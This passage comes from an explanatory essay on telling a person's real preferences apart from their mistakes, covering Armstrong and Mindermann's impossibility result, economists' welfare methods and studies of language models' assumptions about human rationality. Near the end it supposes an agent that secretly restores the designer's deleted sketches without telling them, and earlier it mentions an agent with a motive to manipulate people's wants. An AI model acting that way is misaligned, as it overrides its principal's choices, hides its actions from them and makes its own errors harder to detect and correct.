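The size of the constant also matters. One of the NIPS reviewers asked for an upper limit on it, since the result means little if the constant is huge. The reviewer was reading a draft with different formulas, but the published paper doesn't give a number either, and requires only that the constant feel "intuitively low enough". Even a small constant can have a large effect. If a prior halves the probability of an explanation with every extra bit, a 10-bit difference makes one explanation about a thousand times as probable as another. A simplicity prior might therefore strongly favour one of the two opposite accounts of the designer, but there is no reason to expect it to favour the right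 one, because a program that avoids losses can be just as short as one that seeks gains.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Requiring only the reward function to be simple selects the reward that is 0 everywhere, and requiring only the planner to be simple selects the planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time, but a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy is as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses one pair in some situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

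Machine learning rarely uses Kolmogorov complexity and instead uses regularisation, which penalises complicated models in more practical ways. In a note introducing a post by Armstrong, Rohin Shah writes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to those methods, but suggests that they wouldn't be enough. Shah's 2019 experiments also suggest this, because the network that learned people's biases got almost no reward without the assumption that people were close to rational.

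Another NIPS reviewer objected that existing methods perform well enough despite the ambiguity, and that the paper included no data from people. The first objection holds when a machine only has to copy the person, as with the taxi routes. But a machine that should do better than the person has to know which parts of their behaviour to improve on.

### Whether the true account could be the simplest

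Armstrong and Mindermann offer three arguments for their conjecture. One is that an account people would accept has to include a lot of detail about bias. In a well-known experiment, the amount people would pay for goods changed after they looked at the last digits of their social security number. A full account of such a person has to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In a degenerate pair, the corresponding measure of error is the same number everywhere.

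They also argue that an explanation of someone's behaviour depends on who gives it. The psychologist Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans tended to explain behaviour by the person's character, while Indians gave more weight to circumstances. People also disagree about which answer to a puzzle about gambles is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Describing someone's mistakes therefore requires information about the person judging them as well. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for telling wants from errors without finding one.

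These arguments show that the acceptable account is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the behaviour. The designer's policy comes from a brain, so its shortest description must also be very long. That description may work by setting out what the designer wants and then how they pursue it. If so, the degenerate pairs would have to include the true account to reproduce the policy, and would therefore be slightly longer.

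Another objection is that the argument is too strong, because it would also apply to physics. A theory made of laws and starting conditions has degenerate rivals too, such as the "law" that whatever happened had to happen, and physicists ignore these and trust simplicity. However, physicists can test their laws on new experiments, whereas every pair that fits the designer's complete policy makes the same predictions about the designer. Separating wants from mistakes matters only for deciding how to help.

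The conjecture is therefore still open, but much of the problem remains even if it is false. If the simplest description of the designer does contain their true wants, a description with the opposite wants is almost as simple. It only adds two minus signs, one to the wants and one to the way the designer acts on them, and it fits the same behaviour.

### People agree about one another's mistakes

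Most people who see a colleague walk into a glass door will agree that the colleague didn't mean to. People also often guess each other's wishes correctly, and the person whose wishes they guessed confirms it. This seems to contradict the theorem.

Armstrong answers in *Is my result wrong* that people have similar "empathy modules", which evolved for working out what others want. Because these modules are similar, two observers of the same person reach similar conclusions about what that person wants, and so does the person. The modules supply the normative assumptions that let people infer preferences from behaviour. The theorem still holds for an observer without such assumptions.

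Agreement among people therefore shows that they share assumptions, but not that the assumptions follow from the evidence. Armstrong expects these assumptions to work in typical situations and to become unreliable in strange ones, such as a world where people can rewrite their own minds. The assumptions also vary somewhat between people and cultures.

Programmers often add such assumptions without noticing. To build a clickbait detector, for example, they collect headlines that people are likely to click on but wouldn't really want to read. Click records don't show what people really want to read, so the programmers rely on their own sense of which clicks are mistakes. The detector may do badly for readers who would judge those clicks differently.

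A commenter on Armstrong's post replied that the same reasoning would prove that computers have no files. Physics alone doesn't determine which patterns of charge on a disk are a file, but nobody doubts that files exist. Values could likewise be a useful way of describing people, defined by something like "what a person does serves their values better than most of what they could have done". This sensible definition would rule out the cake-hater, but it is also an assumption about the planner, so adopting it means accepting the theorem's conclusion that some such assumption is necessary. It also doesn't specify what the person could have done, which is unclear if they never noticed that the drive could compress files.

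### Asking the person, or looking inside

If the cake-eater says "I love cake", that adds no new evidence, because speaking is also behaviour and the complete policy already includes it. Someone who hates cake and always does what serves them worst would say the same thing. That is an absurd description of a person, but people sometimes misreport what they want, and an observer has to decide when to believe them.

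*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gives an ordinary example. When people ranked what made them want an AI system's help with writing, they put urgency first, although it had almost no relation to the choices they made. Effort predicted their choices best, with a correlation of about 0.6. People also mentioned urgency in 66 per cent of their later explanations, but in only 20 per cent of the reasons they gave at the time. The study treats the choices as the real preferences and the rankings as errors. One could equally suppose that people do care most about urgent messages and keep asking for help with the wrong ones. What people say is useful evidence, but here it conflicts with what they chose, and neither is enough to show which to trust.

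The theorem treats a planner only as a rule that turns rewards into policies, so it does not cover evidence about how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which such evidence would reveal what the person wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only a pair of tens could beat. Bob is playing as if he has them, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, which in this hand is the exact opposite aim. If she decided by calculating the odds from the cards, she expected to win and wanted the money, whereas a decision based on Bob's confidence would mean she expected to lose and wanted him to have it.

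This works only if the observer can tell which process in Alice's brain is about cards and which is about Bob. In a computer program, accurate variable names might show this, but neurons have no such labels.

Sometimes even a fully labelled program isn't enough to show what a machine wants. Armstrong's earlier post describes a machine that presses one button until somebody presses a switch, then presses a second button until somebody presses the switch again. The machine may want to press the first button, in which case the switch makes it act against its wishes. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch lets it do what it wants. Or the switch may change what it wants. An observer can read the machine's whole program and still have no reason to prefer one of these explanations to the others.

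Advertising, medication and social pressure can act as switches of this kind in people. If the designer starts buying a product after an AI system shows them an advert for it, the purchase could mean that the advert either informed or manipulated them. An agent that treated every purchase as a sign of preference would have a reason to manipulate people into wanting things that are easy to supply.

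### Whether language models already have the assumptions

A language model has learned from a great deal of text in which people explain each other's behaviour. If people share the missing assumptions, the model may have learned them from that text.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports two tests of this, using models from 2024. In one, models saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, taking it instead of two other sweets is stronger evidence than taking it instead of one. When GPT-4o could reason first, its ranking of the choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, and at 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets.

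In the other test, models predicted which of two gambles people would choose, across 9,831 problems. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

The two results are consistent because people also treat each other as more rational than they are. The models seem to have learned how people interpret behaviour, rather than how people behave. An agent needs roughly this knowledge to dismiss the cake-hater, but the knowledge includes the usual human errors. If the designer takes a long-shot bet because they misjudged the odds, both a person and a model may conclude that the designer enjoys risk.

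*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models that reason before answering did better on questions about people's beliefs and intentions, but sometimes substituted their own point of view for the other person's. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 studies of strategic games and found that models generally played more fairly, more cooperatively or closer to a Nash equilibrium than people did. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.) A model that interprets a person's choice by what it would have meant by the same choice may therefore misread the person.

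A language model's assumptions are therefore useful but difficult to check. Researchers can test the model's predictions against what people do, but not how it divides behaviour into wants and mistakes, because a different division would make the same predictions. Comparing the model's judgements with people's, as Liu and colleagues did, shows whether it shares people's assumptions. This is reassuring only where those assumptions are sound and people agree on them.

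If the designer deletes drafts every Friday and spends Monday morning looking for them in the bin, almost any person or model would classify the deletions as a mistake. If the designer instead keeps 40,000 sketches and never opens them, some people would call this sensible caution and others a failure to let go. Both opinions appear in the text a model is trained on, and the designer's behaviour fits either.

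## Assumptions that separate preferences from mistakes

An agent can't tell from the designer's behaviour alone whether the 40,000 unopened sketches are a sensible precaution or a failure to let go, so it needs a further assumption. Economists have proposed several, because they want to advise people who save too little or smoke too much without simply imposing their own tastes. Some let an observer infer a great deal, and others very little.

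### Starting from an obvious preference

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), begin with choices where it is obvious what the person wants. Those choices show what the person believes, and the beliefs then help to explain choices where their wants are less obvious. In their example, someone bets on a fair coin, and each bet pays one amount for heads and another for tails:

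| Previous flips | Chosen bet (heads, tails) | Rejected bet (heads, tails) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120, $90 | $85, $120 |
| None | $90, $120 | $120, $85 |
| Three heads | $85, $120 | $120, $90 |
| Three tails | $120, $85 | $90, $120 |

After three heads, both bets offer an even chance of $120, but the chosen one otherwise pays $85 instead of $90. Someone who knew the odds and wanted more money would never choose it. This person must therefore think that tails is now more likely, and their choice after three tails shows that they then think heads is more likely. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an outcome is "due" because it hasn't come up recently. The inference assumes only that the person wants more money and that a dollar is worth the same to them whichever way the coin lands.

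The same person, again after three heads, would rather have 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails than 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. If they knew the odds, this would be a strange choice, since it gives them the same chance of each fruit but less of it. The gambler's fallacy explains it. They have put the oranges on the side they think will come up, so they must like oranges more. Suppose they think tails has a 70 per cent chance, and that the value of fruit rises in proportion to the amount. If an apple is worth a and an orange o, their choice means that:

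0.3 × 4a + 0.7 × 4o > 0.3 × 5o + 0.7 × 5a

This simplifies to 1.3o > 2.3a, so an orange is worth at least about 1.8 times as much to the person as an apple. An observer who assumed that the person made no mistakes could not have learned this.

*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) turns the example into a general method. The observer infers a person's beliefs from choices whose aim is obvious, compares them with the facts, and looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains other choices. Suppose the designer deletes a font they use every week. The space this frees is worth £5 to them, and buying the font again would cost £200. If they care about money as most people do, they must have been more than 97.5 per cent sure that a copy existed. If the agent looks and finds no copy, it has discovered a mistaken belief. It shouldn't then treat the drafts the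 designer deleted on the same day as worthless, because the designer may have thought those were copied too.

The method fails when a person's aim is less obvious than it looks. Someone whose savings are in shares might bet that the market will fall, even though they don't expect it to, because they would need the money more if it did. A bet on one's own behaviour can also be an incentive. A person who bets that they will exercise, but usually watches television instead, may be overconfident or may be trying to make themselves exercise.

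We may also know that someone has made a mistake but not which one. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetic, then asks for it during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to what she wants if she had been unable to imagine the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she had understood the pain and lacked the self-control to go through with her plan. There is some evidence for failures of imagination in other settings, though it doesn't settle which explanation fits the woman. In a 2002 experiment that Kőszegi and Rabin cite, heroin addicts who were not craving the drug paid less for a future dose of a substitute than addicts who were craving it, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation.

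Even a person who never makes mistakes can be hard to help. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, point out that economists usually assume that people choose what makes them happiest and that their happiness with an outcome doesn't depend on what else they could have chosen. Suppose the designer always says yes when a charity asks for a free logo. Saying yes is worth 5 to them, and saying no is worth 3 because it would make them feel guilty. Not being asked might be worth 4 or 7, but their replies to charities would be the same either way. An agent that filters out these requests makes the designer worse off if not being asked is worth 4 and better off if it is worth 7. Asking whether they want the filter may not help, since choosing it could make them feel just as guilty.

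### Ranking only what people never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, judge what is better for a person from the person's choices, without guessing what the person was trying to achieve. They count x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any frame. A frame is a feature of the situation, such as the wording or which option is the default, that may affect the choice but that the observer considers irrelevant to how good the result is. They assume that choices deserve respect whether or not they reflect some deeper aim.

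Suppose the agent describes three plans for the old drafts in two ways, and the designer chooses as follows:

| Plans on offer | Described by what they keep | Described by the space they free |
|---|---|---|
| Archive or compress | Archive | Compress |
| Archive or delete | Archive | Archive |
| Compress or delete | Compress | Compress |
| All three | Archive | Compress |

The designer never chooses deletion when another plan is available, so the rule ranks archiving and compressing above deletion. It doesn't rank those two against each other, because the designer's choice between them depends on the wording. One of the wordings may have misled the designer, but the agent can reject deletion without knowing which. If the agent had relied on the second wording alone, it would have ranked compressing above archiving, perhaps wrongly.

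Bernheim and Rangel's ranking can never form a loop. If a were better than b, b better than c, and c better than a, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, because a better option would always be available. People do choose one, so the loop cannot exist. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule that never ranks an available option above the one a person chose ranks only some of the pairs that theirs does.

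Because the rule is so cautious, it often gives no answer. If someone chooses the meal over the doughnut in advance, but the doughnut over the meal at the shop, the rule ranks neither higher. Some people would trust the choice made in advance, away from temptation, and others would trust the choice made in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the choices can't settle which to trust. They allow an observer to discard choices made by someone who was confused or manipulated, but deciding which ones to discard requires another normative assumption.

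The rule can also give a wrong answer when a person makes the same mistake in every frame. If the designer wrongly believes that the drafts are backed up, they may choose deletion however the agent words the options. The rule then ranks deleting the drafts above keeping them.

Someone must also decide which features of a choice belong to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if another person made the choice. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. By this test, the rudeness of taking the last apple seems to belong to the frame, because it disappears if the host hands the apple to the guest. The rule then gives no ranking between an apple and nothing, although the host might reasonably think the guest would like one.

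### Letting people correct themselves

An observer could instead let the person judge what counts as a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of choice from decision theory. One was that someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it applied to a choice between lotteries or to choose for themselves, and their decision could affect their pay. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, the researchers included the opposite of each rule, such as that the same person should pick C over A. Participants selected the ordinary rules about 85 per cent of the time and the opposites about 10 per cent.

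They then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules in them. Wanting to follow a rule didn't help people do so. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, the researchers showed people each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices, and let them change either, both or neither:

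| Response | Ordinary rules, 468 conflicts (%) | Opposite rules, 124 conflicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47 | 20 |
| Gave up the rule | 13 | 35 |
| Left the conflict alone | 37 | 33 |
| Something else | 3 | 11 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that people's revised choices are closer to what they want, because people have more information when they revise. On that assumption, almost half of the conflicts with ordinary rules came from mistaken choices. But people might revise a choice because a researcher just showed them a rule that it breaks. In a follow-up with 500 people online, the researchers tested only the rule that mixing two lotteries equally with a third shouldn't change which is better. People changed their choices to fit this rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, and did the same for the opposite rule.

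Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data so that people with many conflicts didn't count for more. People selected all six ordinary rules more often than their opposites, but they were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit the ordinary rule than to fit its opposite in only two cases. These were the rule about A, B and C, and the rule that removing a rejected option shouldn't change someone's pick. When Bayle and colleagues tested the second of these on 451 new participants, 78 per cent selected it, but 51 per cent selected its opposite, so at least 29 per cent selected both. People who broke the rule corrected an average of 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The effect remained, but it was much smaller than in the original study.

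Bayle and colleagues conclude that people don't see violations of the other four rules as mistakes, but there is too little data to show this for all four. For one rule, there were only seven conflicts with the opposite version to compare.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, use a similar procedure, but break each inconsistency into steps small enough to seem self-evident. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that the two main ways of testing whether violations are mistakes both involve some "education" or "preaching". An agent could use a gentler version by asking the designer whether they want to treat finished jobs alike, then showing them the three they treated differently. This would not reveal the mistake about the backup, because someone who wrongly believes a backup exists can delete every draft without breaking any rule.

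### Testing for choices that could be improved

Some researchers look for signs of a poor decision without asking the person to revise it. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) defines a choice as improvable if an ideal adviser would choose differently. This adviser has the same information as the person, knows exactly what they want and never miscalculates. The paper compares three ways of detecting such choices, using data from more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

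In the main tasks, people chose between a certain amount and a lottery with a $30 prize. For example, they might choose between $14 or $16 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of $30, which is worth $15 on average. Someone who cared only about the average would take the certain amount half the time, but people took it about three-quarters of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether this caution was a preference or a mistake:

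| Method | Sign of an improvable choice | What it implied |
|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | The person misstates the chances or prizes | Caution is not a mistake |
| Asking about confidence | The person rates their confidence below 50 out of 100 | A lack of caution is a mistake |
| Matching patterns | The same pattern appears in tasks with a right answer | Caution is a mistake |

People who described the options correctly took the certain amount 75 per cent of the time, and those who didn't took it 67 per cent of the time, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the caution. People with low confidence took it 43 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for everyone else. For the third method, the researchers replaced each lottery with a calculation, so people might choose between $14 and "0.5 × $30", both for certain. People still favoured the option that needed no calculation,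 although it was larger only half the time.

Follow-up experiments undermined the second and third methods. People often had low confidence because they didn't know how the lottery would turn out or barely minded which option they got, rather than because they thought they had decided badly. Many people had also mistaken the sums for lotteries, and the pattern was much weaker among those who understood the sums. Checking people's understanding was more reliable, but it missed about a quarter of the wrong answers in the tasks with sums, where mistakes should be easiest to find.

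An agent that asks the designer how sure they are about deleting the drafts could make the same error. The designer might answer "about 60 per cent" because they haven't thought it through, or because they have but can't know whether the client will come back.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

Other researchers write down a formula for preferences and another for errors, and fit both to the same choices. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people repeatedly choose between two ways of giving small payoffs to themselves and a stranger. Other participants predicted the choices. A simple version of their formula gives each option this value:

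value = self-interest × own payoff + altruism × other's payoff − envy × amount behind − guilt × amount ahead

The model assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose an option the more they value it, and it estimates how random their choices are. One model describes an observer who uses these formulas and updates beliefs about the chooser by Bayes' rule after each choice. This model predicted people's guesses better than the alternatives.

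Most choosers gave their own payoff about nine times as much weight as the stranger's, and they disliked being ahead more than being behind. The people predicting their choices shared the correct assumption that self-interest would dominate, but wrongly assumed that choosers would mind being behind more than being ahead.

The preferences inferred from a person's choices depend on the formula used to represent them. Suppose someone chooses a payoff of 4 each over 5 for themselves and 1 for the stranger. If their own payoff has a weight of 1, altruism above 1/3 would explain this without any guilt, and guilt above 1/4 would explain it without any altruism. A choice between 3 each, and 3 for themselves and 5 for the stranger, could help separate the two. Someone moved only by altruism would take the second option, while someone moved only by guilt about being ahead would be indifferent. But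 if the formula had no term for altruism, no set of choices could reveal it, and some of its effect would be counted as guilt. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 formulas to reduce this risk. All of them still treat an unexplained choice as random, even if the chooser had a reason unrelated to payoffs.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) allows for more kinds of error. It studies language models playing games about shared resources. A model may contribute little because it gives little weight to the other player's interests or to later rounds, or because it fails to plan ahead. The method estimates these factors together, along with a tendency to repeat the last action, imprecise choice and occasional lapses in which the model picks at random. It fixes the scale of the preferences by making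 the sizes of the main weights add up to 1.

Changing the stakes can separate some of these explanations. Suppose the designer archives 95 per cent of finished jobs and deletes the rest. They might strongly prefer archiving but pick at random one time in ten, and so delete the job half of those times. Or they might be Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1 and value archiving 2.94 more than deleting. If the jobs mattered twice as much, a designer who sometimes picks at random would still delete 5 per cent of them, but a Boltzmann-rational designer would delete only 0.3 per cent. This test assumes that people don't become more careful when more is at stake.

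Abels and colleagues predicted new choices better when they allowed for errors than when they assumed perfect planning. Models fitted to one game also had some success in predicting choices in the others, but preferences estimated from a separate set of 15 tests (ten established and five new) did not consistently predict those choices. The researchers had told the language models what to value, and the inferred preferences broadly matched these instructions. Most studies of people cannot check their inferences this well, but where an inferred preference differs from the instruction, the language model may not have followed the instruction or the method may have inferred its preferences incorrectly.

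Both methods can find only the errors on their lists, and neither list includes a false belief like the one the designer held about the backup.

### Whether preferences are the right target

All these methods try to recover preferences from flawed choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors argue that this is the wrong aim, because a ranking of outcomes leaves out the values and reasons behind it. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects could agree on. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that a list of preferences can't distinguish lasting values from passing wishes, and calls for richer models of what people value.

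The designer may be keeping the 40,000 sketches out of affection, because they hope to sell the collection, or because sorting them would be tedious. In each case they would rather keep the sketches than spend a weekend on them. But an agent's offer to sort and delete them would help only if the reason is tedium.

The best reply is that preferences can cover more than what happens to the files. Someone who finds sorting tedious would prefer that another person did it, while someone fond of the sketches would not. A reward function can represent this difference if it includes who does the work and what is lost. An agent also has to choose between actions, so it needs some way to rank them even if it starts from values.

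This reply shows that preferences can represent the result of someone's reasons, but it doesn't show that an agent could find the right preferences without knowing those reasons. The designer has probably never considered most of the situations the agent will meet, and their reason for keeping the sketches is a better guide to what they would want in those situations than a list of past choices. Reasons are hard to infer too, since people sometimes invent them afterwards. The proposal about roles avoids some of this difficulty because, before deleting anything, a good assistant would mention that the backup has stopped, whatever the designer's reasons.

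### When a machine overrules a choice

A machine that can label choices as mistakes may start to reverse them, which can do harm even if its test for mistakes is fairly good. In the tasks with sums, Bernheim and colleagues found that people who had described the options incorrectly still chose the larger amount 65 per cent of the time. People had described the options incorrectly in about 23 per cent of all choices. Since each task had only two options, a machine that reversed all of these choices would have corrected about 8 in every 100 choices overall and spoiled about 15.

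Bernheim and colleagues use the test to decide which choices to ignore when inferring what people want, not which choices to reverse. If someone misunderstood the options, their choice is a poor guide to what they want, even if it happened to turn out well. Likewise, an agent can stop treating the designer's deletions as evidence about the drafts without restoring every file. Bernheim and colleagues also argue that overruling someone's free choice requires a high standard of proof, so wrongly calling a choice a mistake is worse than failing to spot a mistake.

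The kind of mistake an agent attributes to a person also matters. Bernheim and colleagues discuss the claim that people who drink too many sugary drinks give too little weight to their health. Researchers could show that these people have false beliefs about the risks or haven't thought about them. But if someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no further fact can prove them wrong. Similarly, an agent can show the designer that the backup stopped in March, but it can't show that they ought to care more about their old drafts.

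Kőszegi and Rabin's example of a gambler is the strongest case for overruling someone. After coin A lands heads three times, the gambler chooses the worse of two bets on it, which pays $102.50 on average. On a new coin B with slightly lower prizes, they would choose the better bet, which pays $120 for heads and $89 for tails, or $104.50 on average. They might still insist on coin A, because its prizes are higher and they think they can predict it. Taking coin A away would earn them $2 more on average, but they would keep the same false belief. Explaining that past flips don't affect the next one might help them with later bets as well.

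A machine that overrules people can also make its own errors harder to detect. Suppose an agent infers that the designer deletes sketches on impulse, and restores them every Friday without telling the designer. Because the sketches always come back, the agent never learns whether the designer would have missed them. If the designer notices that the drive is full and deletes the sketches again, the agent may treat this as another impulsive deletion.
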